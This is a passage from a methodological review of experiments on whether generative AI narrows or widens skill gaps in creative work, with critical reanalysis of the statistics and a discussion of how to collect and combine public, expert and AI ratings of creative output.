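This gives a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If some of the 133 users had missing scores, the p-value would be slightly higher. It would be 0.055 with 118 users, which is about the number implied by the p-value of 0.16 that Chen and colleagues report for the correlation of 0.13. With 133 users, correlations that round to 0.43 and 0.13 could give p-values from 0.044 to 0.060. The evidence for a drop in persistence is therefore suggestive, whichever side of 0.05 the p-value falls on.

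A bigger problem is that the artists chose whether to use AI. Those who refused it may have had a settled style and consistent results. The control group includes artists of every kind, so artists like these would raise the correlation there but not among AI users. The correlation could then be lower among AI users even if AI had no effect.

A safer comparison would include all 168 people with access. Suppose the roughly 35 who did not use it were as consistent as the control group, with a correlation of 0.43, and otherwise had similar scores to the users. The correlation among everyone with access would then be about 0.19, and the p-value for the difference would be about 0.11. The researchers could calculate the exact figures from their data.

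Even a real drop in the correlation would not show that the gap in points narrowed. The quality of an image generator's pictures varies partly by chance, and this added randomness could weaken the correlation between the two scores without bringing the artists' work closer in quality. AI reduced the share of low-quality illustrations, but it also increased the share of high-quality ones. Together, the results are weak evidence that the gap narrowed among trained artists. They don't show whether AI changed the gap between artists and beginners, because the researchers recruited only people with art-related education or work experience.

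### AI as author and AI as adviser

In both experiments, the AI could produce a picture that people then edited or accepted. An AI can also leave the work to the user and comment on the result. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, compared these two roles in advertising. Experts and non-experts wrote ad text without AI, with an early language model as a "ghostwriter" that did most of the writing, or with the model as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on their own text. The researchers ran the ads on major social media platforms and counted each ad's clicks.

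Using AI as a sounding board improved the non-experts' ads. Using it as a ghostwriter brought no significant benefit and made the experts' ads worse. Chen and Chan attribute this to anchoring on the AI's draft. Kalman and Wan (2026) point out in *Harnessing Abundance* that the ghostwritten ads were also more alike.

Using the AI as a sounding board could narrow the gap by improving the non-experts' work, whereas using it as a ghostwriter could narrow it by making the experts' work worse. Chen and Chan say that the sounding board closed the gap, and part of their evidence is that it brought the non-experts' ads closer in meaning to the experts'. An ad can resemble an expert's without being as good, so the number of clicks is a better test of whether the gap closed.

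Clicks have the advantage of coming from real people who don't know they are judging anything. But people click on an ad because it catches their eye, and a misleading or irritating ad can do that too. The platform may also show different ads to different kinds of people, in which case some of the difference in clicks would be due to the audience and not the writing.

*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (2026) cites a 2024 study by McGuire and colleagues, in which people were less creative when they revised an AI draft than when they wrote their own. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers presented the task as creating together with the AI. This suggests that the problem is partly how people see their role, so experts need not always do worse when AI writes the first draft.

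Research on visual ads found almost the opposite of Chen and Chan's result. According to a research summary from NYU Stern, ads made entirely by AI got up to 19 per cent more clicks per view than ads by human experts, while using AI to modify the experts' ads brought no significant improvement. The results may differ because the image generator made better ads than the experts and the early language model did not. Staying close to an AI draft does harm only if the draft is worse than what the person would have made alone. If the draft is better than even an expert's work, anyone can submit it unchanged, and the skill gap might disappear. This is a guess, because the summary doesn't compare more and less skilled people.

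An AI adviser also has to know something the user doesn't. In *Artly*, Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang (2026) gave 38 digital artists feedback on their unfinished illustrations from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Most found it useful for improving their work, but the most proficient artists said it wasn't specific or deep enough for them. This fits the idea that feedback narrows the gap by helping weaker artists more, though Rajabli and colleagues asked what the artists thought of the feedback, not whether it improved their illustrations. A stronger model might give the best artists advice they could use, and then feedback would no longer favour the weaker ones.

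## When the user must direct the AI and choose among its outputs

Someone using AI to write or draw must describe what they want, look for faults in the result, ask for changes and decide which version to keep. A professional may do all of this better than a beginner. For example, a beginner might ask for a nice picture of a harbour, while an illustrator might ask for low evening light from the left and then notice that the boats cast shadows in two directions. AI could therefore widen the skill gap even if everyone uses the same model.

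The benefit of having several AI drafts depends on how well the user can choose between them. Suppose readers' scores for four versions of a story have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the best is on average 10.3 points better than one picked at random. If a user's own ratings correlate at r with the readers' scores, picking a favourite gains 10.3 × r points on average. An editor with a correlation of 0.8 gains 8.2 points and a beginner with a correlation of 0.3 gains 3.1, a difference of 5.1 points. If the four versions are more alike, with a standard deviation of only 1 point, the difference falls to half a point.

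Skilled people can keep a lead like this even when AI has narrowed the skill gap. If the editor and the beginner would have been 30 points apart on their own, and the AI now does all the writing for both, it has cut the gap from 30 points to 5.1. AI widens the gap only if directing it well adds more to skilled people's lead than giving everyone the same help takes away.

### Artists and laypeople with the same image generator

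*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* compared 50 professional artists, who averaged 22 years of work in visual art, with 49 laypeople. The study matched the two groups on education and on whether English was their first language, so any lead the artists had probably reflects domain expertise more than general ability. Everyone used Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast image generator from 2023. In each of eight rounds, participants saw a reference picture, wrote a prompt of up to 30 words and chose one of the four pictures generated from that prompt.

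In the first four rounds, participants had to copy the reference picture as closely as possible. In the last four, the creative task, they had to make a picture as different from it as possible, although their prompt had to start with a fixed description of the original subject. The best entries changed the style, hid the subject or turned it into something else. Software called CLIP, which converts pictures into lists of numbers, scored how similar each new picture was to the reference, with a score of 1 for identical pictures.

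The table shows how far the artists were ahead, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Average of all four pictures | Picture the participant chose |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.04) | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.04) |
| Creative task | 0.02 (0.002 to 0.04) | 0.026 (0.003 to 0.05) |

Most participants had similar average scores, so these small differences put the artists ahead by roughly 0.8 standard deviations in copying and 0.4 in the creative task. Artists also made the single best picture in both tasks. The researchers nevertheless describe the laypeople as only a small step behind.

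The artists' lead came from their prompts, which were longer and more often specified a style. Both features were associated with better scores. The researchers found no difference between the groups in how well they chose among the four pictures (p = 0.71). However, pictures from the same prompt had an average similarity of more than 0.9, much like the four nearly identical stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether artists choose better when the options really differ.

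Differences in effort could explain part of the artists' lead. The researchers recruited the artists mostly through one co-author's contacts, and about a fifth of them waived their fee because they wanted to take part in a scientific experiment. The laypeople came from Prolific and earned €3.75. The researchers reasonably reply that such motivation is part of what makes someone an artist, but the lead may still not come entirely from visual skill. The same co-author made the reference pictures, so the artists may have been more familiar with the pictures' styles.

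The study shows a skill gap among people using AI, but it can't show whether AI narrowed or widened that gap, because nobody made a picture without AI. Professional artists would presumably copy a picture far better than laypeople with pencil and paper. If their lead there were two standard deviations, a lead of 0.8 with AI would mean that AI had closed more than half the gap.

Distance from a reference picture is also a poor stand-in for creativity. It measures one kind of novelty but not usefulness, and no human judged the pictures, so a dull or ugly picture could score as well as a striking one. The task did require some skill, since the researchers found that prompts made of random words scored worse on average than the participants' own.

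The researchers also had GPT-4o, which can interpret pictures, write prompts. In the copying task, its prompts beat the laypeople's by 0.04 and did not differ significantly from the artists' (p = 0.11). In the creative task, they beat the artists' by 0.05 and the laypeople's by 0.07, though the best individual pictures still came from people and GPT-4o's were less varied. A layperson who let GPT-4o write the prompts would therefore, on average, have done about as well as the artists in copying and better in the creative task. AI can take over the skill of prompting, at least when the goal is as simple as making a picture different.

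### Old prompts on a new model

Users may also need to change how they direct an AI when a better model comes out. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 1,893 people in December 2023. Each person was randomly assigned to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting the prompts. All three models are now old. Participants wrote at least ten prompts to reproduce a picture, such as an architectural photograph, and the best fifth earned an extra $8. The researchers again used CLIP to measure how similar the generated images were to the original.

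People using DALL-E 3 got 0.0164 closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, a gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer, so the gain could have come from the model, the prompts or both. Jahani and colleagues later ran each group's prompts on both models to separate the two effects. The table shows average similarity to the target relative to DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2.

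| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Changing only the model (top row) accounts for 0.0084, or 51 per cent, of the gain, and changing only the prompts (right-hand column) accounts for the rest. This split is uncertain because the p-value for the prompts' contribution is 0.024, which implies a confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.015. Better prompts could therefore account for very little of the gain or for most of it. On DALL-E 2, the longer prompts brought no significant benefit (p = 0.56), presumably because the older model could not use the extra detail.

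Jahani and colleagues then examined whether these gains depended on skill, which they measured by how well people did in the experiment. Their regression gives the following estimates for people near the bottom and the top of the ranking. (The calculation treats the ranking as running from 0 to 100, because on a scale from 1 to 10 the coefficients would not reproduce the average gains.)

| Source of gain | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | p-value for the trend |
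|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Adapted prompts | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.02 |

The better model narrowed the gap by helping weaker users more. Jahani and colleagues conclude that users of all skill levels benefited similarly from adapting their prompts. But the estimated benefit of adapting prompts also falls as skill rises, almost as steeply as the benefit of the better model. That estimate is just less certain, with a margin of error about twice as wide. The estimates lean against their theory, which predicted that skilled users would gain more from adapting.

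Everyone in the experiment had some AI, so this narrowing comes from comparing a stronger AI with a weaker one. Part of it may be regression to the mean. Someone whose prompts happened to suit DALL-E 2 would rank highly and then tend to gain less when the same prompts went to DALL-E 3.

When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, it removed 58 per cent of the benefit of DALL-E 3 (confidence interval 40 to 76 per cent). It often added unnecessary details or changed the user's meaning. GPT-4o succeeded as a prompt writer, but it had been given the reference picture and the task, whereas GPT-4 had only the user's words. An AI is unlikely to take over directing successfully without information about what the user is trying to make.

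### People who monitor their own thinking

Directing an AI well may also depend on how closely people monitor their own thinking (metacognition). A writer who notices that the plot has stalled can ask for help with that, while one who only senses that something is wrong may ask for "a better version" and get the same plot in fancier prose.

Sun et al. tested this idea with 250 employees of a technology consulting firm in China in August 2023. A randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT for about a week. Their supervisors, who didn't know about the experiment, rated how creative each of the 250 employees had been at work. Two outside raters scored the novelty and usefulness of each employee's written suggestions for protecting privacy in a digital workplace. Access to ChatGPT raised the supervisors' ratings by 0.84 points on a five-point scale and novelty by 0.25 points. The gain in usefulness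 was not significant after adjusting for other differences between employees.

Employees who reported more planning and monitoring (metacognition) seemed to get more out of ChatGPT. Sun et al. asked everyone whether they'd had access to useful information and the freedom to switch tasks or take a mental break, which they call cognitive job resources. ChatGPT raised this measure by 1.01 points for people one standard deviation above average in metacognition, compared with a non-significant 0.26 points for people one standard deviation below. People with more of these resources also got higher creativity ratings, so Sun et al. conclude that ChatGPT made employees more creative by increasing these resources, especially for those with strong metacognition.

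The creativity ratings themselves give less support to the idea that employees with more metacognition gained more from ChatGPT. For each extra point of metacognition, the effect of ChatGPT was 0.45 points larger for novelty, which is significant, and 0.32 points larger for usefulness, which is not. For the supervisors' ratings, it was 0.17 points smaller. These figures leave out the part of the effect that ran through job resources. Adding that part for the supervisors' ratings (0.62 × 0.23 = 0.14 points) brings the difference to −0.03, so supervisors saw about the same improvement whatever the employee's metacognition.

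Even the result for novelty is only weak evidence that metacognition widens the skill gap in creative work. Among employees without ChatGPT, each extra point of metacognition was associated with suggestions that were 0.51 points less novel, after adjustment for motivation, job resources and several other traits. With ChatGPT, the deficit was only 0.06 points. ChatGPT therefore seems to have removed a disadvantage for people with strong metacognition rather than given them an advantage, and it's not clear why they would have had that disadvantage. Employees also rated their own metacognition after the week was over, when using ChatGPT could already have affected how they saw themselves.

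### An AI that left people the hard part

AI can also favour skilled people by changing which work is left for them. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, studied work split between AI and people at a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. A conversational bot followed a fixed script to find out which customers were interested, and human agents then tried to persuade those customers to buy. Unlike ChatGPT, the bot gave the agents no ideas or wording, so they had nothing to prompt, correct or choose from.

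According to a summary under the same title by Temple University's Translational Research Center (2025), the researchers randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers to teams with or without the bot, and divided 40 agents into higher-skilled and lower-skilled groups. They measured creativity by the share of customers' questions that fell outside the bot's training and that agents answered successfully. Agents working with the bot answered 2.33 times as many of these questions and sold nearly twice as many cards. Most of the gain went to the higher-skilled agents.

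Interviews with 28 agents suggest why. The bot removed the hang-ups and half-hearted conversations that had filled much of the agents' day, leaving them with serious customers, who asked harder questions. Luo, Jia and colleagues report in *From Mundane to Creative* that skilled agents enjoyed this and used the time to develop new sales scripts. Less skilled agents felt nervous and demoralised, and many did not want the company to expand the bot's role.

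The same could happen in creative work if an AI wrote all the routine product descriptions and left junior copywriters with the difficult briefs that used to go to senior colleagues. But answering an unexpected question about a credit card requires only modest creativity, and the comparison between skill groups includes only 40 people. The experiment gives stronger evidence that removing easy work can widen a skill gap than that generative AI widens it.

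### How much direction an interface allows

Designers of AI tools can decide how much users can direct them. Hosanagar and Ahn's short-story experiment compared three ways for students to work with ChatGPT 3.5. One group had to let ChatGPT produce the idea, outline, draft and edits. These students could only accept its work or ask it to try again, and were not allowed to suggest ideas of their own. The second group planned their stories themselves, and the third could share every stage with ChatGPT.

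Four people rated each story from 1 to 7. The slopes below show how many extra points a student's AI-assisted story typically earned for each extra point on the story they had written alone the day before.

| Student's role | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects ChatGPT's work | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Supplies the idea and outline | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Shares every stage with ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.09 |

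Skill made almost no difference in the first group, but its stories were about a third of a point worse on average than those of the other two groups. Hosanagar and Ahn report that the weaker writers gained nothing extra from this arrangement and that the better writers did worse under it, which narrowed the gap between students. One participant "struggled to redirect the storyline without giving it ideas/examples/nudges".

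The slopes of the first two groups differ by 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.14. This difference could be due to chance, so it is only suggestive evidence that the rules changed the value of skill. Hosanagar and Ahn also trained all the students in prompting beforehand, which may have made their ability to direct ChatGPT more similar.

An experiment with a restrictive interface may therefore understate what skilled people can do with AI. For example, the skilled writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment could not ask GPT-4 for a better plot than anyone else got, which may be partly why the gap narrowed.

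### Do stronger models need less direction?

Jahani and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of what happens as AI improves. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the capability of the AI, s is the user's skill at prompting and x is the effort the user puts in. Each unit of effort costs the user k. A user who weighs quality against effort will then reach a quality of

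Q* = 1 − k / (θs)

Suppose k is 0.05 and two users have skills of 0.4 and 0.8. With an AI of capability 0.5, they reach 0.75 and 0.875, a gap of 0.125. With an AI of capability 1, they reach 0.875 and about 0.94, and the gap is half as large.

This result depends on the assumption that nobody can score above 1. Copying a picture has a perfect score, and a better AI brings everyone closer to it. A short story has no such limit, so a better AI might instead magnify the differences between its users, as better execution did with the difference between two writers' ideas in the earlier example.

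Jahani and colleagues state that a better AI makes more effort worthwhile. By their own formula, this is true only for users whose quality is below 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent of perfect. Above that level, a better AI should lead people to put in less effort. In the example, the less skilled user's best level of effort falls from 6.9 units to 5.2. In the experiment, however, people put in more effort with the better AI, writing longer prompts for DALL-E 3 than for DALL-E 2. But DALL-E 2 was so weak a model that this may be weak evidence about current ones.

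More recent experiments suggest that how much the user must direct the AI depends on how clear the goal is. Participants in the 2026 trial of Figma Make had a picture of exactly what to build, and those in the Argentine experiment with GPT-4.1 had an email that set out the problem. In both experiments, AI closed most of the gap between the groups.

Directing the AI seems to have mattered more in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. In this experiment, 179 students, mostly engineers, spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. Students who could write precise requests, check the answers and refine them benefited more from ChatGPT. Giving beginners a map of the topics to study made their results less unequal, perhaps because they then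 knew what to ask about.

That experiment involved learning rather than creative work, and the students rated their own skill with AI before it began. Because they were learning about language models, students who were used to working with chatbots may also have found the material easier. None of these three experiments compared a weaker model with a stronger one, so they can't show whether users now need to give less direction than in 2023.

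An AI could also need less direction if it had more information about its user. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, asked 331 people to write a marketing campaign for an imaginary company selling lab-grown meat. Some used a generic assistant. Others used one that was given all or part of the information from a survey and an interview about their personality, experience and way of working. An AI judge, whose scores correlated at 0.72 with those of human experts, rated the quality of the campaigns.

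With the generic assistant, campaigns were rated 0.33 points higher for each additional marketing skill a person had. With the fully personalised assistant, the estimate was 0.10 points. The personalised assistant may have made up for some of what less skilled people failed to ask for, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Everyone in the experiment had an assistant, so the results also can't show how large the skill gap would have been without AI.

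Kelley and colleagues also had the AI write 100 campaigns with no user. Every one scored 8 out of 10 for quality, so the AI needed no direction to produce competent work on this task. But these campaigns were much more alike than those that people wrote with AI. They scored 31.8 on a 'creativity' scale based on how far each campaign was from the average one, compared with 53.7 for people using the generic assistant. People added variety, but the scale doesn't measure whether an audience would have liked the results any better.

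## How to have the public judge creative work

To find out whether an audience likes a story or picture, researchers need scores from ordinary potential readers or viewers, a method called public evaluation. Tastes differ and some people score everything generously, so researchers collect several people's scores for each work and combine them. How they collect and combine the scores affects how large the skill gap looks.

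### Setting up the ratings

In *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI*, Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024) had members of the public judge writing by people and chatbots. They asked 1,250 Americans to write up to 1,000 characters about an imaginary invention or a society of the future. In May 2023 they also collected 224 answers from GPT-4 and 216 from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Another 3,336 people read 20 texts each and scored them from 0 to 10 for how creative, original, surprising and useful they were.

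Raters should belong to the work's intended audience. These texts had no particular audience, so people recruited through Prolific were a reasonable choice, as were the 600 ordinary readers who rated Doshi and Hauser's short stories. Parents or children should rate a picture book, and people who read fantasy should rate a fantasy story.

Hiding who made a work requires removing names and any other clues in the text or file. A text pasted from a chatbot may still begin with "Here is your story", and an image file can contain the name of the program that produced it. Bohren and colleagues told about two thirds of their raters nothing about AI. They argue that this was not deceptive, because they asked only about creativity and made no claims about who had written the texts.

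Each rater should see a random selection of works in random order. If raters could choose, science-fiction fans would pick the science fiction and push up its scores. Bohren and colleagues drew 20 texts at random for each rater. Once a group of raters had given a text ten ratings, they stopped showing it to that group, so that later raters could rate the texts that still needed ratings.

Researchers should also fix the questions in advance and say which one matters most, so that they can't later pick whichever gives the most interesting result. Asking many questions may add little. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, had 255 people rate drawings on five scales, including originality, vividness and how much they liked them. A single underlying score accounted for 85 per cent of the variation across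 the five scales. Original drawings may be more likeable, but the raters may also have formed one overall impression and reported it five times. To measure novelty and usefulness separately, researchers could ask different people about each.

Spelling seems to have little effect on creativity ratings. Bohren and colleagues had ChatGPT correct grammar and typing errors in the human texts before some of the raters saw them, and average creativity scores barely changed (−0.04 points, standard error 0.07). But an average over all the texts could hide a larger effect on the worst-spelt ones. In an experiment on skill gaps, correcting everyone's text would also remove one advantage AI gives weak writers.

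### How many ratings each work needs

Rating reliability is the share of the variation in average ratings that reflects real differences between works rather than chance differences between raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average rating from r, the reliability of a single rating.

Choose units in which single ratings have a variance of 1. Real differences between works then contribute r, and chance contributes 1 − r. Averaging the scores of k raters leaves the real differences alone and divides the chance part by k, so the reliability of the average is

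R = r / (r + (1 − r) / k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Ratings per work | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Atzori and colleagues had four raters score each text, while Doshi and Hauser had about twelve readers rate each story. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2, the average of four ratings would have a reliability of 0.50, and the average of twelve would have a reliability of 0.75.

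Researchers can estimate reliability from their own data by splitting each work's ten raters into two random groups of five and correlating the groups' average ratings across all the works. A correlation of 0.56 would be the reliability of five ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, with r = 0.56 and k = 2, then gives a reliability of about 0.72 for all ten.

Unreliable ratings make a gap measured in points less certain but don't bias it, because chance errors average out over many works. They shrink a gap measured in standard deviations, because the noise inflates the standard deviation. With a reliability of 0.56, a true gap of one standard deviation would appear as 0.75 standard deviations.

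Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as a liking for happy endings. An average can also hide a divided audience. A story that half the readers score 9 and half score 1 has the same average as one that everybody scores 5, though a publisher might much prefer the first. It is therefore worth reporting how many readers gave each work a very high score.

### Harsh and generous raters

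Suppose Anna gives story X an 8 and story Y a 6, while Ben gives Y a 3 and story Z a 2. The average scores are 8 for X, 4.5 for Y and 2 for Z, so X seems to be 6 points better than Z. But Ben gave Y 3 points less than Anna did, so he may be a harsher judge. Anna put X 2 points above Y, and Ben put Y 1 point above Z, which makes X only 3 points better than Z.

Rater fixed effects make this correction for all the raters at once. The regression includes a separate number for each rater's generosity:

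score = quality of the work + generosity of the rater + chance

In the study by Bohren and colleagues, some raters scored much more generously than others. The regression results imply that differences between raters' average scores accounted for about 32 per cent of all the variation in creativity scores. If all raters had been equally generous, that figure would have been only about 5 per cent, due to chance differences in the 20 texts each rater read.

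If researchers assign works to raters at random, harsh raters add noise but no bias, and rater fixed effects remove some of that noise. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2 and differences in raters' generosity account for 32 per cent of the variation in ratings, removing those differences raises the reliability to 0.2 / 0.68, or 0.29. The average of ten ratings then has a reliability of 0.81 instead of 0.71. The real improvement would be a little smaller, because researchers can only estimate how generous each rater is.

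Rater fixed effects can separate a rater's harshness from the effect of AI only if each rater sees works of several kinds. If Anna reads only AI-assisted stories and Ben reads only unaided ones, nobody can tell Ben's harshness from the effect of AI. Fixed effects also don't correct for differences in how widely raters spread their scores. One person may score everything between 4 and 6 while another ranges from 0 to 10, and the second will have more influence on the measured gap unless researchers rescale each person's scores.

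### Choosing between two works

Paired comparisons avoid the problem of generosity, because the rater only has to say which of two works is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these choices into scores. It gives each work a score s and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring work i to work j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

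Two works with equal scores each win half of the comparisons between them. If story A beats story B in 75 per cent of comparisons, A's score is higher by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10. If B also beats C 75 per cent of the time, A's score is 2.20 higher than C's, and A should beat C 90 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. Raters don't have to compare every pair, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the works and no work wins or loses every time.

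The skill gap is then a difference between scores. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the stories in a group are equally good. If skilled writers' stories beat less skilled writers' stories 75 per cent of the time without AI and 60 per cent of the time with it, the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.41. The scores have no upper limit, so the ceiling problem largely disappears.

However, these scores are only relative, so adding 5 to all of them would not change any of the probabilities. Raters therefore need to compare AI-assisted stories with unaided ones too. Otherwise the researchers will know that the gap narrowed but not whether the less skilled writers improved or the skilled ones got worse. The model also assumes that all the works lie on one scale of quality, which is doubtful if half the raters love horror and half hate it. And a rater has to read two stories to make one choice, so the method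 suits pictures and slogans better than long texts.

### Experts, AI judges and markets

Public ratings show what a work's potential audience thinks of it on average, but the result depends on who is on the panel. Rondini and colleagues had raters fill in a questionnaire about how they respond to art before seeing any drawings, which makes it possible to check whether people who care more about art score differently. The measured skill gap could differ greatly between these groups. If art lovers gave professionals 5.5 and beginners 3.5, while other viewers gave them 4.8 and 4.0, the gap would be 2.0 points among art lovers and 0.8 among the others, so a gallery and a greetings card maker would need different figures.

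Experts can judge whether a work meets professional standards. MIT News reports that the professionals who graded texts for Noy and Zhang did so as if they had encountered the texts at work. Experts may notice that a plot is stale when ordinary readers find it fresh, or mark down a technical fault that the public doesn't mind. But they are expensive, so a study often uses only three to five, and one person's taste can then greatly affect the result.

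AI judges are cheap and can score thousands of works in an afternoon. According to *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026), people have long seen creative work as resistant to automation because it rests on human judgement, interpretation and expression. Judging such work may call on the same abilities. Rondini and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 drawings by 27 visual artists, 26 non-artists and the image generator Stable Diffusion, which worked from either a basic prompt or one that included a participant's idea. At least 30 human raters scored each drawing without knowing where it came from.

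Human raters scored the artists 0.42 points higher than the non-artists. The non-artists did about as well as the generator with human ideas, and the generator with the basic prompt came clearly last. GPT-4o, which scored the same drawings, gave higher marks overall and reliably lower marks only to the pictures from the basic prompt. Its scores for artists and non-artists did not differ significantly, so an experiment with GPT-4o as the judge might have reported that there was no skill gap for AI to narrow. GPT-4o's scores also exceeded human ratings especially for AI-generated pictures, which would exaggerate the benefit of using AI.

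Newer models may judge pictures better than GPT-4o did. The AI judge that Kelley and colleagues used for marketing campaigns agreed fairly well with human experts. Before relying on an AI judge, researchers should compare its scores with the public's on a sample of works. They should do this separately for works by skilled and less skilled people, made with and without AI, because the scores can match the public's overall and still be too high for one of these groups.

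Market behaviour shows what people choose when nobody has asked for their opinion. Besides clicks on advertisements, researchers can count how often viewers mark a picture as a favourite. Zhou and Lee did this with a dataset of over 4 million artworks in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*. Researchers can also look at sales. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam of an online marketplace that let AI-generated images compete with images made by people. But a well-known artist's pictures get more views and favourites partly because the artist already has followers. If skilled people tend to have more followers, market data will exaggerate the skill gap.

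### Can raters tell that AI was involved?

Bohren and colleagues told 1,146 of their raters that AI had written some of the texts and asked them to guess which. Anyone who got at least 15 out of 20 right earned an extra £0.50. The table shows how often they guessed "AI" and the study's average creativity scores.

| Who wrote the text | Average creativity | Raters who guessed "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 5.4 | 37% |
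| People with AI | 5.9 | 59% |
| GPT-4 alone | 7.2 | 61% |
| Bard alone | 4.5 | 37% |

Raters did better than chance with GPT-4's texts but were wrong 39 per cent of the time. They were no more suspicious of Bard's texts than of those written by people, perhaps because they expected AI to write well.

GPT-4 alone scored higher than people with AI help, and 43 per cent of its answers ranked in the top tenth, compared with 4 per cent of answers by people working without AI. Most of the people with AI used GPT-3.5, but even those who used GPT-4 averaged only 5.8. Bohren and colleagues suspect that the prompts made the difference, because they had explicitly asked GPT-4 for creative answers, while participants may just have pasted in the question. They note that Charness and Grieco, who used the same task and also recruited raters through Prolific, but used GPT-3.5 and a plain prompt, found that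 AI answers scored lower than human ones. Ratings of the human texts were similar in the two studies, which is some evidence that public ratings are repeatable.

The half-point lead of people with AI over people without it may not be due entirely to the AI. Bohren and colleagues recruited the people with AI from those who already had a ChatGPT or Bard account, who may write differently even without AI.

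Raters also gave lower scores to texts that they believed were AI-generated. The difference was 0.11 points for creativity and 0.21 for usefulness, after subtracting each text's average score from raters who had not been told about AI. This adjustment accounts for the possibility that texts that look AI-generated are worse, but not for the possibility that a rater disliked a text first and then guessed that a machine had written it. The effect of suspicion on scores could therefore be smaller than these differences, or zero.

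### What an AI label does

Randomly assigning labels to creative work shows whether believing that AI made it changes how people respond. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) first played 99 people instrumental music, all of it composed by humans. Listeners were less likely to imagine a story if they thought a computer had composed the piece. But a dull listening experience might have caused them to think so, so in a second study Wu and Holmes randomly labelled pieces as composed by a human or by AI. The 300 listeners imagined a story for 57 per cent of the pieces labelled human and 50 per cent of those labelled AI. Who had really composed the pieces made no detectable difference.

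Labels have a similar effect on writing. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes research in which thousands of readers rated a text lower when they thought a machine had written it. This held for poetry and prose, across emotional tones, and for stories about people, animals, aliens and robots.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether the penalty extends to what readers will pay. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author. They told 654 Americans that the story was representative of Brown's work, and also told a random half that it came from ChatGPT. Partway through, they stopped the readers and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it. A random draw then set the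 price, so readers had no reason to understate what the ending was worth to them.

Readers who knew that ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower on a combined measure of qualities such as originality, authenticity and atmosphere. But they spent about as long reading it and offered almost the same amount of money (a difference of 0.2 cents, p = 0.86) and work. About 37 per cent of all participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but did not significantly change how much money they offered.

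Abel and Johnson take this as a sign that people's stated bias against AI may not affect what they do, but their experiment was probably too small to establish that. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending, so a 0.28 standard deviation fall in ratings should have lowered offers by about 1.3 cents, from an average of roughly 18. The experiment could rule out only a fall in offers of more than 0.18 standard deviations, which would be 2.7 cents if offers had a standard deviation of 15 cents. Offers may therefore have fallen by the expected 1.3 cents.

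The readers who didn't see the label also believed they were reading an acclaimed author, so some of the drop in ratings may come from the absence of a famous name. Everyone had also read half the story before making an offer, and a label might matter more to someone deciding whether to start reading.

In an experiment on skill gaps, an honest label would usually say that a person made the work with AI. Columbia Business School reports on research in which people rated art with this label as less creative and valuable than art labelled human-made, but more creative and valuable than art labelled as made by AI alone. The human label raised ratings only when people also saw art labelled AI-generated. Labelling some works in a set as AI-generated can therefore change the scores of the others.

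### When suspicion falls unevenly

If raters suspected everyone's work equally, the penalty would lower all scores by the same amount and leave the skill gap unchanged. But a beginner may paste in the AI's text as it is, while an experienced writer rewrites it until raters can't tell that AI was used. In the made-up example below, a rater who suspects AI takes off one point.

| | Score without suspicion | Raters who suspect AI | Measured score |
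|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled, no AI | 4.0 | 30% | 3.7 |
| Skilled, no AI | 6.0 | 30% | 5.7 |
| Less skilled, with AI | 5.5 | 80% | 4.7 |
| Skilled, with AI | 6.5 | 30% | 6.2 |

AI really narrows the gap from 2.0 points to 1.0, but the measured gap falls only to 1.5. Suspicion hides half of the narrowing.

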